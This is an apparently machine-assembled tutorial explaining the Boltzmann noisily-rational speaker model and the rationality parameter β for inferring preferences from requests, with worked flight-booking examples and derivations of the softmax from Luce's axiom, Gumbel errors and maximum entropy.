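# Noisily rational speakers: the Boltzmann model and the rationality parameter in inferring preferences from language

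## What can a listener learn about preferences from what someone asks for?

Inferring preferences from language means working out what a person values from what they say. The standard example is a traveller who looks at a few flights and tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The agent can just book that flight, or it can also treat the request as evidence of what she likes and use it next month, when different flights are on offer and she hasn't yet asked for one. People do not always ask for what they value most, so the agent also needs to estimate how reliably her requests reflect her preferences. Researchers call a speaker *noisily rational* if she usually asks for something she values highly but sometimes asks for something worse.

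Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, use the JetBlue request to separate two sources of evidence, the flight the speaker wants and the words she uses to ask for it. Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive on the screen. An agent that knows only which flight she wants might guess that she likes JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. She could have identified the same flight by saying "the expensive flight", but she named the airline, which makes it more likely that the airline was what mattered to her. The agent still doesn't know how she feels about the price. She may well prefer cheap flights, all else equal, and have accepted the fare.

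### Rewards, contexts and trajectories

To reason about this exactly, the agent needs a way to write preferences down. A *reward function*, r, scores each outcome by how much the speaker values it. Researchers usually take it to be a weighted sum, which multiplies each of an outcome's features by a weight and adds up the results. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. Suppose a traveller gives 3 points to JetBlue and takes off 1 point for every 100 dollars of fare. A JetBlue flight at 300 dollars then scores 3 − 3 = 0, a Delta flight at 200 dollars scores −2 and an American flight at 100 dollars scores −1. She likes the JetBlue flight best and the Delta flight least. Only the differences between scores matter for that ranking, so a score of 0 does not mean she is indifferent.

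Lin and colleagues describe each flight by eight such features. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of sum for mushrooms, whose colour and markings determine how good they are to pick. The recommendation task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) also uses this set-up. It describes each flight by four numbers (departure time, duration, stops and price) and does not give the assistant the user's weights. But a weighted sum cannot represent a traveller who wants JetBlue for long flights and has no view about short ones, unless someone adds a feature for that combination.

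The *context*, M, is the situation in which the speaker speaks, including the outcomes available to her. It determines how much a listener can learn from her request. If every available flight is a JetBlue flight, asking for one of them reveals nothing about her airline preferences. If she can choose between a 300-dollar JetBlue flight and an otherwise identical 100-dollar American flight, and she asks for the JetBlue flight because she prefers it, then flying JetBlue instead of American is worth at least 200 dollars to her. If the American flight cost 290 dollars, the same request would show only that flying JetBlue instead is worth at least 10 dollars to her.

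A *trajectory*, ξ, is anything the listener could do or bring about in a context. The word comes from robotics, where it means a whole course of action, such as a robot's path across a room to a door. In the flight task, a trajectory is a single flight. The agent sees a set of flights, books one, and then sees a new set that does not depend on its earlier bookings. Computer scientists call this kind of one-step choice problem a *contextual bandit*. Sumers and colleagues choose it to separate learning what someone values from planning a sequence of actions, which has its own difficulties.

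### Reasoning backwards from the request

The agent wants to get from the request to the weights. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the step:

P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(u | θ, M) × P(θ | M)

On the right, P(θ | M) is how credible the agent found a set of weights θ before the traveller spoke, and P(u | θ, M) is how likely a traveller with those weights would have been to produce the utterance u in this context. The agent's new credence in θ should be the product of the two, rescaled so that the credences add up to one, which shifts credence towards weights that made the utterance more likely.

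Suppose the traveller choosing among the three flights above is one of three people, each equally likely at the start. The JetBlue fan has the weights already given. The other two don't care about airlines. The big spender gains a point for every 100 dollars of fare, perhaps because she associates high fares with comfort, and the bargain hunter loses a point for every 100 dollars. Suppose for now that each of them always asks for her favourite flight. The chances of each wording below are invented for illustration.

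| Traveller | Favourite flight | Chance of saying "the JetBlue flight" | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue fan | JetBlue, 300 dollars | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Big spender | JetBlue, 300 dollars | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Bargain hunter | American, 100 dollars | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the agent had learned only which flight she wanted, say from a click, it would have assigned the fan and the spender a probability of 0.5 each. Her wording raises the fan's probability to 0.75, because a spender would have mentioned the price more often. The agent can start the next conversation with these probabilities. If the next screen offers JetBlue at 100 dollars and Delta at 300, the fan and the spender want different flights, so a second request will give strong evidence about which one she is.

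All of this depends on the column of chances, which comes from a model of the speaker. The phrase "the JetBlue flight" picks out the same flight whoever says it. To infer preferences from it, the agent also needs to model which flight a person with given weights would ask for and how she would word the request. The conclusion changes with the model. For example, if travellers name the airline out of habit, whatever they care about, then the fan and the spender are both 0.9 likely to say "the JetBlue flight", and the agent learns nothing from the wording beyond what it learned from the choice of flight. Lin and colleagues face the same doubt in their task, where someone who says she likes the cheap JetBlue flight may like JetBlue in general or may simply be using the airline's name to single out one good flight.

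### Preferences from behaviour

People were inferring values from choices long before anyone applied the idea to language. Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and call this revealed preference. The version in computer science is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning covers long sequences of them. The flight task therefore applies the method to a simpler case than its inventors intended.

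The method can help a system learn a skill from an expert whose priorities are hard to spell out. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. It may be difficult to write down how a driver should trade off the things that matter on the road, but one can watch someone who drives well and treat her as maximising a weighted sum of known features.

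Behaviour alone rarely identifies a person's preferences. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the central difficulty, that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. The fan and the spender are a small example. So is a traveller who values all flights equally, since any flight she picks is as good as the others. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond by treating each observed action as evidence, updating a prior over reward functions, and keeping the whole resulting distribution rather than seeking a single answer. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in the flight example, with actions in place of words.

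Designers of conversational systems have also adopted this approach. *Where and What* (2026) describes a recommender that treats the user's turns in the dialogue as observed behaviour and inverts a model of the user's decision process to infer which item they want.

Earlier applications of inverse reinforcement learning to language first identified the action the words referred to, then inferred the reward from that action as if the person had performed it. Lin and colleagues object that this discards the wording. In the flight example, this approach would treat the fan and the spender as equally likely.

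### Preferences from words

Linguistics and cognitive science provide tools for learning from a speaker's wording. The *Rational Speech Acts* framework (RSA) is a family of mathematical models of how people understand each other. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, trace it to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that talking is a form of rational action and that listeners work out what a cooperative speaker meant. The basic model has three layers. A *literal listener* takes words at their conventional meaning and does not ask why the speaker chose them. A speaker chooses words by considering how a literal listener would interpret them. A *pragmatic listener* uses Bayes' rule to infer what would have led such a speaker to choose those words.

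The stock example is "Alex ate some of the cookies." Most people take this to mean that Alex left at least one, although the sentence is literally true if he ate them all. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through this case with four cookies and a speaker who can say "all", "some" or "none". The literal listener who hears "some" rules out zero and assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of one, two, three and four cookies.

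A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four can truthfully say "all" or "some". The literal listener would give the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.25 after hearing "some". At the setting Degen uses, the speaker picks words in proportion to those probabilities, so she says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true thing she can say, so she says it with probability 1. When the pragmatic listener hears "some", the probability that Alex ate all four therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 0.06.

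Hearing that Alex ate "some" of the cookies lowers a listener's belief that he ate them all, but not to zero, and a strong enough prior can outweigh the effect. Degen notes that if everyone knows Alex eats everything he is served, the most likely explanation may still be that he finished the cookies.

The listener interprets "the JetBlue flight" in the same way, by asking what else the speaker could have said and who would have said it. In most RSA studies, though, the listener infers a fact or an object. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) uses a display with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" leans towards the blue square (0.6 against 0.4), because a speaker who meant the circle could have identified it outright by saying "circle". That listener only has to identify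 the shape, but a booking agent that has found the right flight still has to infer why the speaker wanted it, which is where RSA meets inverse reinforcement learning.

A pragmatic listener takes a risk that a literal listener avoids. Sumers and colleagues point out that if the listener's model of the speaker is wrong, his inferences will be wrong. The simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) include a case where a pragmatic listener thinks the speaker is giving advice for many future decisions when she has fewer in mind. He reads too much into her words and does worse than a listener who takes them literally.

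### Why the speaker has to be able to slip

The worked example assumed that every traveller asks for her favourite flight. This assumption is convenient, but it lets a single mistake override strong evidence. Suppose an agent has good reason to be 95 per cent sure that a traveller cares only about price, and gives the remaining 5 per cent to the possibility that she would pay up to 50 dollars extra for JetBlue. JetBlue costs 220 dollars and Delta costs 200, but she misreads a fare and asks for the JetBlue flight. The assumption implies that someone who cares only about price would never make that request, so the agent multiplies 0.95 by zero and becomes certain that she pays extra for JetBlue, however strong its earlier belief was.

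The next day, the same two flights come up and she asks for Delta. A traveller who pays extra for JetBlue would never make that request, so the probability of the second hypothesis also drops to zero. The agent now has no preferences left to attribute to her, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

The problem disappears if we assume that each kind of traveller names the worse of two flights one time in twenty. After the slip, the two hypotheses have weights of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95, so they are equally likely. That is a large change for one misread fare, but the request for Delta the next day brings the agent's confidence back to 95 per cent.

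Ramachandran and Amir say one advantage of their method is that it does not have to assume an infallible expert. It includes a number for how much confidence to place in the expert's choices. Their experiments used the actions of simulated agents, not speech, but there is little reason to expect speakers to be more exact. Goodman and Frank say that listeners in their framework idealise speakers, and they acknowledge a large body of evidence that real speakers are egocentric and error prone. They are mainly concerned with the choice of words. The traveller who misreads a fare makes her mistake earlier, when she chooses which flight to ask for, and her words then describe that flight accurately.

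A flat error rate of one in twenty is still crude, because it makes a slip that costs her 20 dollars as likely as one that costs her 500. Lin and colleagues instead use a softmax formula, in which the chance that a speaker refers to an option rises with its reward.

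## How does the Boltzmann model turn preferences into a choice of what to refer to?

Lin and colleagues treat most requests as the result of two choices. The traveller first chooses a flight, then chooses words that would get a listener to book it. The agent hears only the words, so it has to consider every flight she might have had in mind and how likely a person with given preferences would have been to want each one.

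A small invented example shows the whole calculation. Each flight has two features: whether it is a JetBlue flight (1 or 0), and how cheap it is, on a scale where 0 is expensive. Flight A is an expensive JetBlue flight, (1, 0). Flight B is a cheap flight on another airline, (0, 1), and flight C is a mid-priced one, (0, 0.5). The agent considers only two sets of weights and treats them as equally likely. Under θ1 = (1, 0.5), the traveller cares twice as much about JetBlue as about cheapness, and under θ2 = (0.5, 1), half as much. Each flight's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

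| Weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 = (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| θ2 = (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Choosing a flight

The *optimality model* is the probability that a traveller with weights θ refers to each available flight. Lin and colleagues use the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics that computer scientists also call a softmax:

P(ξ | θ, M) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′))

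Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the flights in the context. The exponential is always positive, so every flight has some chance of being the one she mentions, and dividing by the sum makes the chances add up to 1. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly a difference in reward affects her choice.

When β = 1, the three exponentials for a traveller with weights θ1 are exp(1) = 2.72 for A, exp(0.5) = 1.65 for B and exp(0.25) = 1.28 for C, which add up to 5.65. She refers to A with probability 2.72 / 5.65 = 0.48. For a traveller with weights θ2, the exponentials are 1.65 for A, 2.72 for B and 1.65 for C, which add up to 6.02, so she refers to A with probability 1.65 / 6.02 = 0.27.

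Suppose the agent is certain that she means flight A, perhaps because she clicked on it. The agent started with equal credence in the two sets of weights, so its credence in θ1 is now 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.27) = 0.64.

At β = 5, the model multiplies every reward by five before exponentiating it. The θ1 traveller's exponentiated rewards become exp(5) = 148.4, exp(2.5) = 12.2 and exp(1.25) = 3.5, so she refers to A with probability 148.4 / 164.1 = 0.90. The θ2 traveller refers to A with probability 12.2 / 172.8 = 0.07. The same click now raises the agent's credence in θ1 to 0.93.

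| β | Chance that θ1 refers to A | Chance that θ2 refers to A | Credence in θ1 after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| infinity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When β is 0, every exponential equals 1 and the traveller picks at random, so her choice doesn't change the agent's credences. As β grows, she becomes more likely to refer to her best flight. The odds that a θ1 traveller refers to A rather than B are exp(0.5β) to 1, which is 1.65 to 1 at β = 1, about 12 to 1 at β = 5 and about 148 to 1 at β = 10. In the limit she always refers to her best flight, which was the assumption that caused the agent's problem with the misread fare.

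Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that at this limit a choice becomes a constraint on the reward function. Under the traveller's weights, the flight she picked must score at least as high as every flight she passed over. If she likes low fares at all, choosing A over B and C means that her weight on JetBlue is at least as large as her weight on cheapness, so the agent can discard any weights that don't fit.

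The constraint and the softmax treat ties differently, though. A traveller who doesn't care about airlines or fares satisfies the constraint whichever flight she picks. Under the softmax, she picks each of the three equally good flights with probability one third at every value of β, including infinity. By Bayes' rule, a choice of A therefore favours θ1 over indifference by a factor of three, whereas the constraint alone rules out neither.

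### Choosing the words

People usually talk to a booking agent rather than click, so the agent also needs a *reference model*, the probability of each utterance given the flight the speaker means. Lin and colleagues build theirs out of a listener. They train a *base listener*, a neural network that takes an utterance and a set of flights and returns a probability for each flight. It is an ordinary instruction follower and does no reasoning about the speaker's motives. They then assume that a speaker chooses words in proportion to how likely those words are to make the base listener pick the flight she means:

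P(u | ξ, M) ∝ P_base(ξ | u, M)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side is only proportional to the probabilities. To get the probabilities themselves, one has to divide it by its sum over everything the speaker could have said, and nobody can list everything a person could say about a flight. Lin and colleagues instead use a fixed list of the short utterances in their training data, excluding duplicates and any that contain digits. In the example, suppose the list has four entries and the base listener responds to them as follows.

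| Utterance | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the JetBlue flight" | 0.87 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| "the cheapest flight" | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| "the mid-priced flight" | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| "the nice flight" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column total | 1.45 | 1.275 | 1.275 |

Each row gives the listener's probabilities and adds up to 1. Dividing each entry by its column total gives the speaker's probabilities. A traveller who means A says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.87 / 1.45 = 0.6. One who means B or C says it with probability 0.065 / 1.275, or about 0.05. A traveller who means A also uses the vaguer phrase "the nice flight" about a third of the time.

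Lin and colleagues also trained a network to predict a speaker's words directly from the flight, but found that predicting them through the base listener worked better.

The agent can now work out how likely each kind of traveller was to say "the JetBlue flight". It doesn't know which flight she meant, so it takes each flight in turn, multiplies the chance that she would refer to it by the chance that she would then use these words, and adds up the results:

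P_action(u | θ, M) = Σ P(u | ξ, M) × P(ξ | θ, M)

At β = 1, a θ1 traveller refers to A, B and C with probabilities 0.481, 0.292 and 0.227. Her chance of saying "the JetBlue flight" is

0.6 × 0.481 + 0.05 × 0.292 + 0.05 × 0.227 = 0.315.

For a θ2 traveller it is

0.6 × 0.274 + 0.05 × 0.452 + 0.05 × 0.274 = 0.201.

The agent's credence in θ1 becomes 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.201) = 0.61, slightly less than the 0.64 it would have reached after a click.

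The utterance is equally unlikely for B and for C, so the sum simplifies to 0.05 plus 0.55 times the chance that the traveller refers to A. At β = 5, this gives 0.547 for θ1 and 0.089 for θ2, so the credence in θ1 is 0.86. At infinite β, the θ1 traveller always refers to A and the θ2 traveller always refers to B, so the sums are 0.6 and 0.05, and the credence in θ1 is 0.6 / 0.65 = 0.92.

An agent that assumes a perfect chooser still doesn't become certain of the traveller's preferences. It believes that a θ2 traveller would never choose to refer to flight A, but it isn't sure that she meant A. She might have meant B and put it badly, or the base listener might have misinterpreted "the JetBlue flight". Lin and colleagues assumed a perfect chooser in the flight experiment by setting β to infinity. Their base listener picked the best flight 74 per cent of the time, which leaves a lot of doubt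 about which flight the speaker meant.

Allowing for noise in the traveller's choice of words also lets the agent keep learning when she contradicts herself. Suppose she says "the JetBlue flight" today and "the cheapest flight" tomorrow, when faced with the same three flights. If the agent assumed infinite β and knew exactly which flight she meant each time, the two phrases together would rule out both θ1 and θ2. If it instead treats her word choice as noisy, it calculates that a θ1 traveller, who means A on both days, would say "the cheapest flight" with probability 0.04 / 1.45 = 0.03, and a θ2 traveller with probability 0.90 / 1.275 = 0.71. Its credence in θ1 then falls from 0.92 to about 0.32.

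But this protection depends on the base listener being unreliable. In the example, hearing "the JetBlue flight" can shift the odds between θ1 and θ2 by at most a factor of 12 (0.6 to 0.05). If a better base listener lowered the 0.05 to 0.001, the credence at infinite β would rise from 0.92 to 0.998, and a slip in her choice of flight would distort the inference almost as much as it did in the misread-fare case. Lin and colleagues suggest that a booking page could let people click on the flight they want as well as describe it, which would work like a base listener that never makes mistakes. A designer who did this would also want to set β to a finite value, because nothing else in the model would allow for a mistaken click.

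An infinite β also makes the agent attribute every surprise to its own misunderstanding of the traveller. If she misreads a fare and clearly asks for the wrong flight, the agent cannot conclude that she made a mistake.

### Utterances that describe preferences

People sometimes tell a booking agent things that are not about any particular flight. For example, one participant in the task said, "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" A model that interprets every utterance as referring to a flight can use this sentence only as evidence about which of three flights she wants, so it loses the rest of the information.

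Lin and colleagues therefore add a second term, P_reward(u | θ), the probability that someone with weights θ would produce the utterance as a description of her preferences. To compute it, another neural network takes the weights, but not the context, and scores each utterance on the list. Under this term, a traveller with given weights is equally likely to describe her preferences in a given way whichever flights are on offer, so the agent can learn from a remark about JetBlue even when they are all JetBlue flights.

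The *nearsightedness weight* mixes the two terms. Lin and colleagues write it α, a letter that linguists often use for something else, and here it means only this weight:

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

With α = 1 the speaker cares only about getting the right flight now, and the agent learns about her preferences only through the flight she seems to mean. With α = 0 she only describes what she likes. Lin and colleagues use 0.5 for their full model. Putting this into Bayes' rule gives the listener's posterior:

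P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(θ | M) × [α Σ P(u | ξ, M) P(ξ | θ, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ)]

Suppose a traveller describing her tastes says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.3 if she is θ1 and 0.1 if she is θ2. These probabilities alone would give a credence in θ1 of 0.75. At β = 1 and α = 0.5, the overall probability of saying it is 0.5 × 0.315 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.307 for the θ1 traveller and 0.5 × 0.201 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.150 for the θ2 traveller, so the credence in θ1 is 0.307 / 0.457 = 0.67.

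| β | She clicks on A | She says "the JetBlue flight" (α = 1) | She says it (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| infinity | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The last column always lies between 0.75 and the column to its left, because mixing the two terms averages two readings of the utterance. The average gives more weight to the reading under which the utterance was more likely overall. A single utterance therefore can't make the agent more confident than the more confident reading would alone. Allowing for descriptions lowers the agent's confidence at infinite β, and at β = 0 it lets the agent learn something from a traveller who chooses a flight at random.

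These differences can change what the agent books, even when it hears the same sentence. Its best guess at her weights is the average of θ1 and θ2, weighted by its credence in each. At β = 1 and α = 0.5 that average is about (0.84, 0.66), and at β = 5 it is about (0.91, 0.59). Suppose the next screen offers an expensive JetBlue flight, (1, 0), and a very cheap flight on another airline, (0, 1.5). The agent that assumes β = 1 expects a reward of 0.84 from the JetBlue flight and 1.00 from the cheap one, so it books the cheap one. The agent that assumes β = 5 expects 0.91 and 0.89, so it books JetBlue.

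If the traveller says "the JetBlue flight" again in front of the same three flights, the agent's credence in θ1 at β = 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.81. This update assumes that each utterance is independent of the earlier ones given her weights, so it probably overstates the evidence from the second "JetBlue". Lin and colleagues noticed that their speakers kept mentioning the same salient features from round to round, while the flights they asked for continued to provide new information about all the features.

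The real task has the same structure but many more possibilities. Each of the eight weights takes one of five values from −1 to 1, which makes 390,625 reward functions. Lin and colleagues start by treating them all as equally likely, and approximate the posterior by sampling rather than evaluating every reward function.

The mixture also implies that each utterance serves only one of the two aims. Lin and colleagues make this simplifying assumption when they train the describing network, but they report that many utterances in their data partly serve both. A traveller who says "one stop that is short" tells the agent which flight to book and something about what the traveller likes. Sumers and colleagues instead combine the two aims in a single score for each utterance. The score is the utterance's usefulness for the present choice times 1/H plus its usefulness for future choices times 1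 − 1/H, where the *horizon* H is the number of decisions the speaker expects the listener to make using the utterance. At H = 2 the present choice has a weight of one half, as it does when α = 0.5.

The two kinds of blending can give quite different speakers. Suppose "flight A, please" is worth 1 for the present choice and nothing later, "I love JetBlue" is worth nothing now and 1 later, and "the JetBlue flight" is worth 0.8 for both. At H = 2 these score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so a careful speaker of the kind Sumers and colleagues describe will say "the JetBlue flight". A speaker who flips a coin between the two aims and then carefully pursues the one chosen will almost never say it. The networks in the flight task favor the highest-scoring phrase much less strongly, so the contrast there is milder, but a single score still accounts more naturally for a phrase that serves both aims.

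### Noise in the choice and noise in the words

In this model a request can mislead the agent because the traveller asked for a worse flight or because she described the flight poorly. The rationality parameter β covers only her choice of flight. For the wording, researchers in the Rational Speech Acts tradition use a second softmax with its own inverse temperature, *utterance rationality* or β_S. Side by side, the two formulas are

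P(ξ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β × r(ξ))

P(u | ξ, M) ∝ exp(β_S × U(u, ξ))

where U(u, ξ) is how useful the utterance u is for getting ξ across. Scontras and colleagues define it as the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener picks the right thing after hearing u, minus a cost for long or awkward phrases. If the cost is zero and β_S is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker chooses words in proportion to the listener's chance of getting it right. That is exactly the form of the reference model in the flight task. Lin and colleagues have no parameter called β_S, but they have in effect fixed it at 1.

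Setting β_S = 3 in the example means cubing every entry in the base listener's table before dividing by the column totals. A traveller who means A then says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.84 instead of 0.6, and one who means B says it with probability 0.0004 instead of 0.05. The agent's credences at β = 1, 5 and infinity are then 0.64, 0.93 and just under 1, almost what they would be after a click. At β_S = 0 the traveller picks one of the four phrases at random whichever flight she means, so the agent's credence stays at 0.5 even if the agent is certain that she chose the best flight.

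A finite β can represent a traveller who misreads a fare, overlooks a flight or gets distracted, and then describes the flight she chose well, but not one who wants the right flight and gives it the wrong name. A finite β_S can represent someone who says "the nice flight" when "the JetBlue flight" would have been clearer.

Whether β_S can also represent outright misnaming depends on how the model defines the literal listener. In much of the linguistic work, an utterance is either true or false of each object, and the literal listener gives zero probability to any object the utterance is false of. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula then splits into a factor for truth, which β_S doesn't affect, and factors for informativeness and economy, which it does. The speaker therefore never says anything false. As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*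 (2021) explains, even a speaker with β_S = 0 picks at random only among the true utterances.

In the flight example, "the JetBlue flight" is true only of A. If meanings were simply true or false, a listener who heard it would be certain that the speaker meant A, at any value of β_S, and an agent that also assumed infinite β would leave no room for error. The flight task leaves that room by using a base listener with graded probabilities, which gives B and C a small chance even after an utterance that is false of them. Scontras and colleagues note that their framework also works with graded meanings, so a designer need not assume that speakers always use the right name.

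Habits of speech fit neither parameter very well. A traveller may say "the JetBlue flight" because airline names come to mind first, without weighing it against the alternatives. If we modelled this by giving other phrases a higher cost, raising β_S would make her favour airline names even more, which seems wrong for a habit. Scontras and colleagues describe an alternative in which each utterance has a *salience*, a measure of how easily it comes to mind. Salience multiplies the speaker's probabilities outside the exponential, so her habit carries the same weight whatever β_S is.

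Some models use only one parameter. Jeon and colleagues apply a single softmax directly to utterances. Each utterance fits a set of outcomes, and its score is the average reward of that set. The score of "the JetBlue flight" is therefore whatever A is worth to the traveller, and the score of "any flight" is the average of A, B and C. Suppose she can also say "the cheapest flight" or "the mid-priced flight". At β = 1, a θ1 traveller says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.37 and a θ2 traveller says it with probability 0.21, so hearing that phrase gives a credence in θ1 of 0.64. At infinite β the credence is 1, because each phrase fits a fixed set of flights, which leaves no doubt about what she meant.

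This is simpler, and it lets Jeon and colleagues treat language in the same way as demonstrations, corrections or switching a robot off. But a single β has to cover both kinds of noise. A traveller who always knows which flight is best but tends to describe it vaguely would need a high β for her choices and a low one for her words. If the agent lowers the single β to account for her vagueness, it also has to assume that she often asks for flights she doesn't want.

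In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) similarly separates two kinds of noise in physical demonstrations. It uses one Boltzmann distribution for the demonstrator's choice of plan and another for how she carries it out, each with its own β. The two parameters serve the same purpose as they do for speech. They allow for someone who chooses a sensible plan but executes it clumsily, or who carries out a poor plan efficiently.

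An agent can't always tell from a single request which kind of noise it is dealing with. In the example, an agent that assumes β = 5 and noisy words has a credence in θ1 of 0.86, and so does an agent that assumes β = 3.5 and perfectly clear words. Their credences differ if the traveller clicks on flight A instead of asking for it. The first agent's credence rises to 0.93 because it attributes part of the noise to her words and so treats the click as a more reliable signal, while the second agent attributes all the noise to her choices and stays at 0.86.

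## Why a softmax, and what does it assume?

The softmax is one of many formulas that would make a traveller more likely to ask for a better flight than a worse one. Researchers chose it partly for convenience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that it gives closed-form expressions for the choice probabilities and the gradients needed to fit them. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have also derived it from assumptions about how people choose, and a listener who relies on one of these derivations has to accept its assumptions.

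### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available, a property called *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. If a traveller is twice as likely to pick flight A as flight B when those are the only two, she should still be twice as likely to pick A as B when a third flight, C, is added.

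Suppose it holds, and every flight has some chance of being picked. Take C as a reference point and let v(ξ) be the odds of picking ξ over C. The odds of A over B are then v(A) to v(B) on every screen, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

P(ξ) = v(ξ) / Σ v(ξ′)

To get a softmax, we also need to specify how v depends on the reward. We could set v equal to the reward, as long as all rewards are positive. In the three-flight example, a click on A would then raise the agent's credence in θ1 to 0.70, compared with 0.64 under the softmax at β = 1. But if every flight came with the same free meal, adding the same amount to each reward, the traveller's choice probabilities would change. To avoid that, the odds of choosing one flight over another must depend only on the difference between their rewards, and the only smooth v with this property is exp(βr). The softmax therefore rests on this second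 assumption as well as Luce's axiom.

The axiom is hard to check for any one person. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the classical results based on it assume data on choices from every possible set of options, which real datasets rarely contain. A booking agent sees a traveller choose from only a few screens, so it mostly has to assume the axiom holds.

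### Random errors of judgment

Economists usually derive the softmax another way, from a random utility model. The traveller always picks the flight that looks best to her at that moment, but she misjudges how good each flight is. She perceives a flight's value as βr(ξ) + ε, where ε is a random error drawn independently for each flight from a Gumbel distribution, so the chance of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

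The chance that a flight's perceived value falls below x is then exp(−exp(βr(ξ)) × exp(−x)). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all the flights fall below x is the product of these terms, and multiplying them just adds up the exponentiated rewards. Call that sum S. To get the chance that A looks best, we integrate over every value x that A might appear to have, while all the others fall below it:

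∫ exp(βr(A)) × exp(−x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)) dx = exp(βr(A)) / S

which is the softmax.

In this derivation, β sets the size of the errors, which have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β reward points. At β = 1, that is more than twice the half-point gap between A and B for a θ1 traveller, so she often ranks them in the wrong order. At β = 5, it is about a quarter of a point.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent, identically distributed errors that reproduces Luce's axiom exactly when people choose among three options as well as two. L. L. Thurstone, who introduced this kind of model in 1927, used normally distributed errors. Luce found that for choices between two options, Thurstone's model and the Gumbel model make almost identical predictions.

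Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker premise. Suppose someone can choose a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk. It seems reasonable that she should be just as likely to choose coffee if there are ten identical servings of each drink. Among models with independent errors of this kind, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee that the probability stays the same.

### Knowing only the average shortfall

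Jeon and colleagues give a third derivation, which makes no claim about what goes on in the traveller's head. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for something good enough, and assume that the traveller's average reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount. Many patterns of choice have the same average. To avoid assuming anything beyond the shortfall, Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

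Maximising the entropy while holding the average reward fixed gives log P(ξ) = βr(ξ) + a constant, which is the softmax again. β is set to the value that produces that average. The more shortfall the traveller tolerates, the lower β is. The shortfalls in the three-flight example are as follows.

| β | Average shortfall under θ1 | Average shortfall under θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
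| 5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| infinity | 0 | 0 |

A traveller who does worse than random choice would need a negative β. Someone who always asks for flight C has the largest possible shortfall under θ1, 0.75, which corresponds to a β of minus infinity.

The two columns differ, so the same β implies a different tolerance for each kind of traveller. It also implies a different tolerance on each screen, so a traveller with a constant tolerance would have a β that changed with the flights on offer. The derivation therefore supports a softmax on any one screen, but not the agent's assumption that β is the same for every traveller and every screen.

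Jeon and colleagues claim that their derivation adds no other assumptions about the person's choice. That seems slightly too strong, because the entropy depends on how we list the options. If we list one flight twice, the most even distribution gives it two shares of the probability.

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) use entropy differently, to measure the effort a person makes to choose less randomly. Their decision maker balances this effort against the value of the outcomes. On this account, a traveller is noisy because precision takes effort, regardless of what an observer knows about her. They also characterise the decision maker's choices by axioms that include only a relaxed form of independence from irrelevant alternatives.

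### How an instruction becomes a choice

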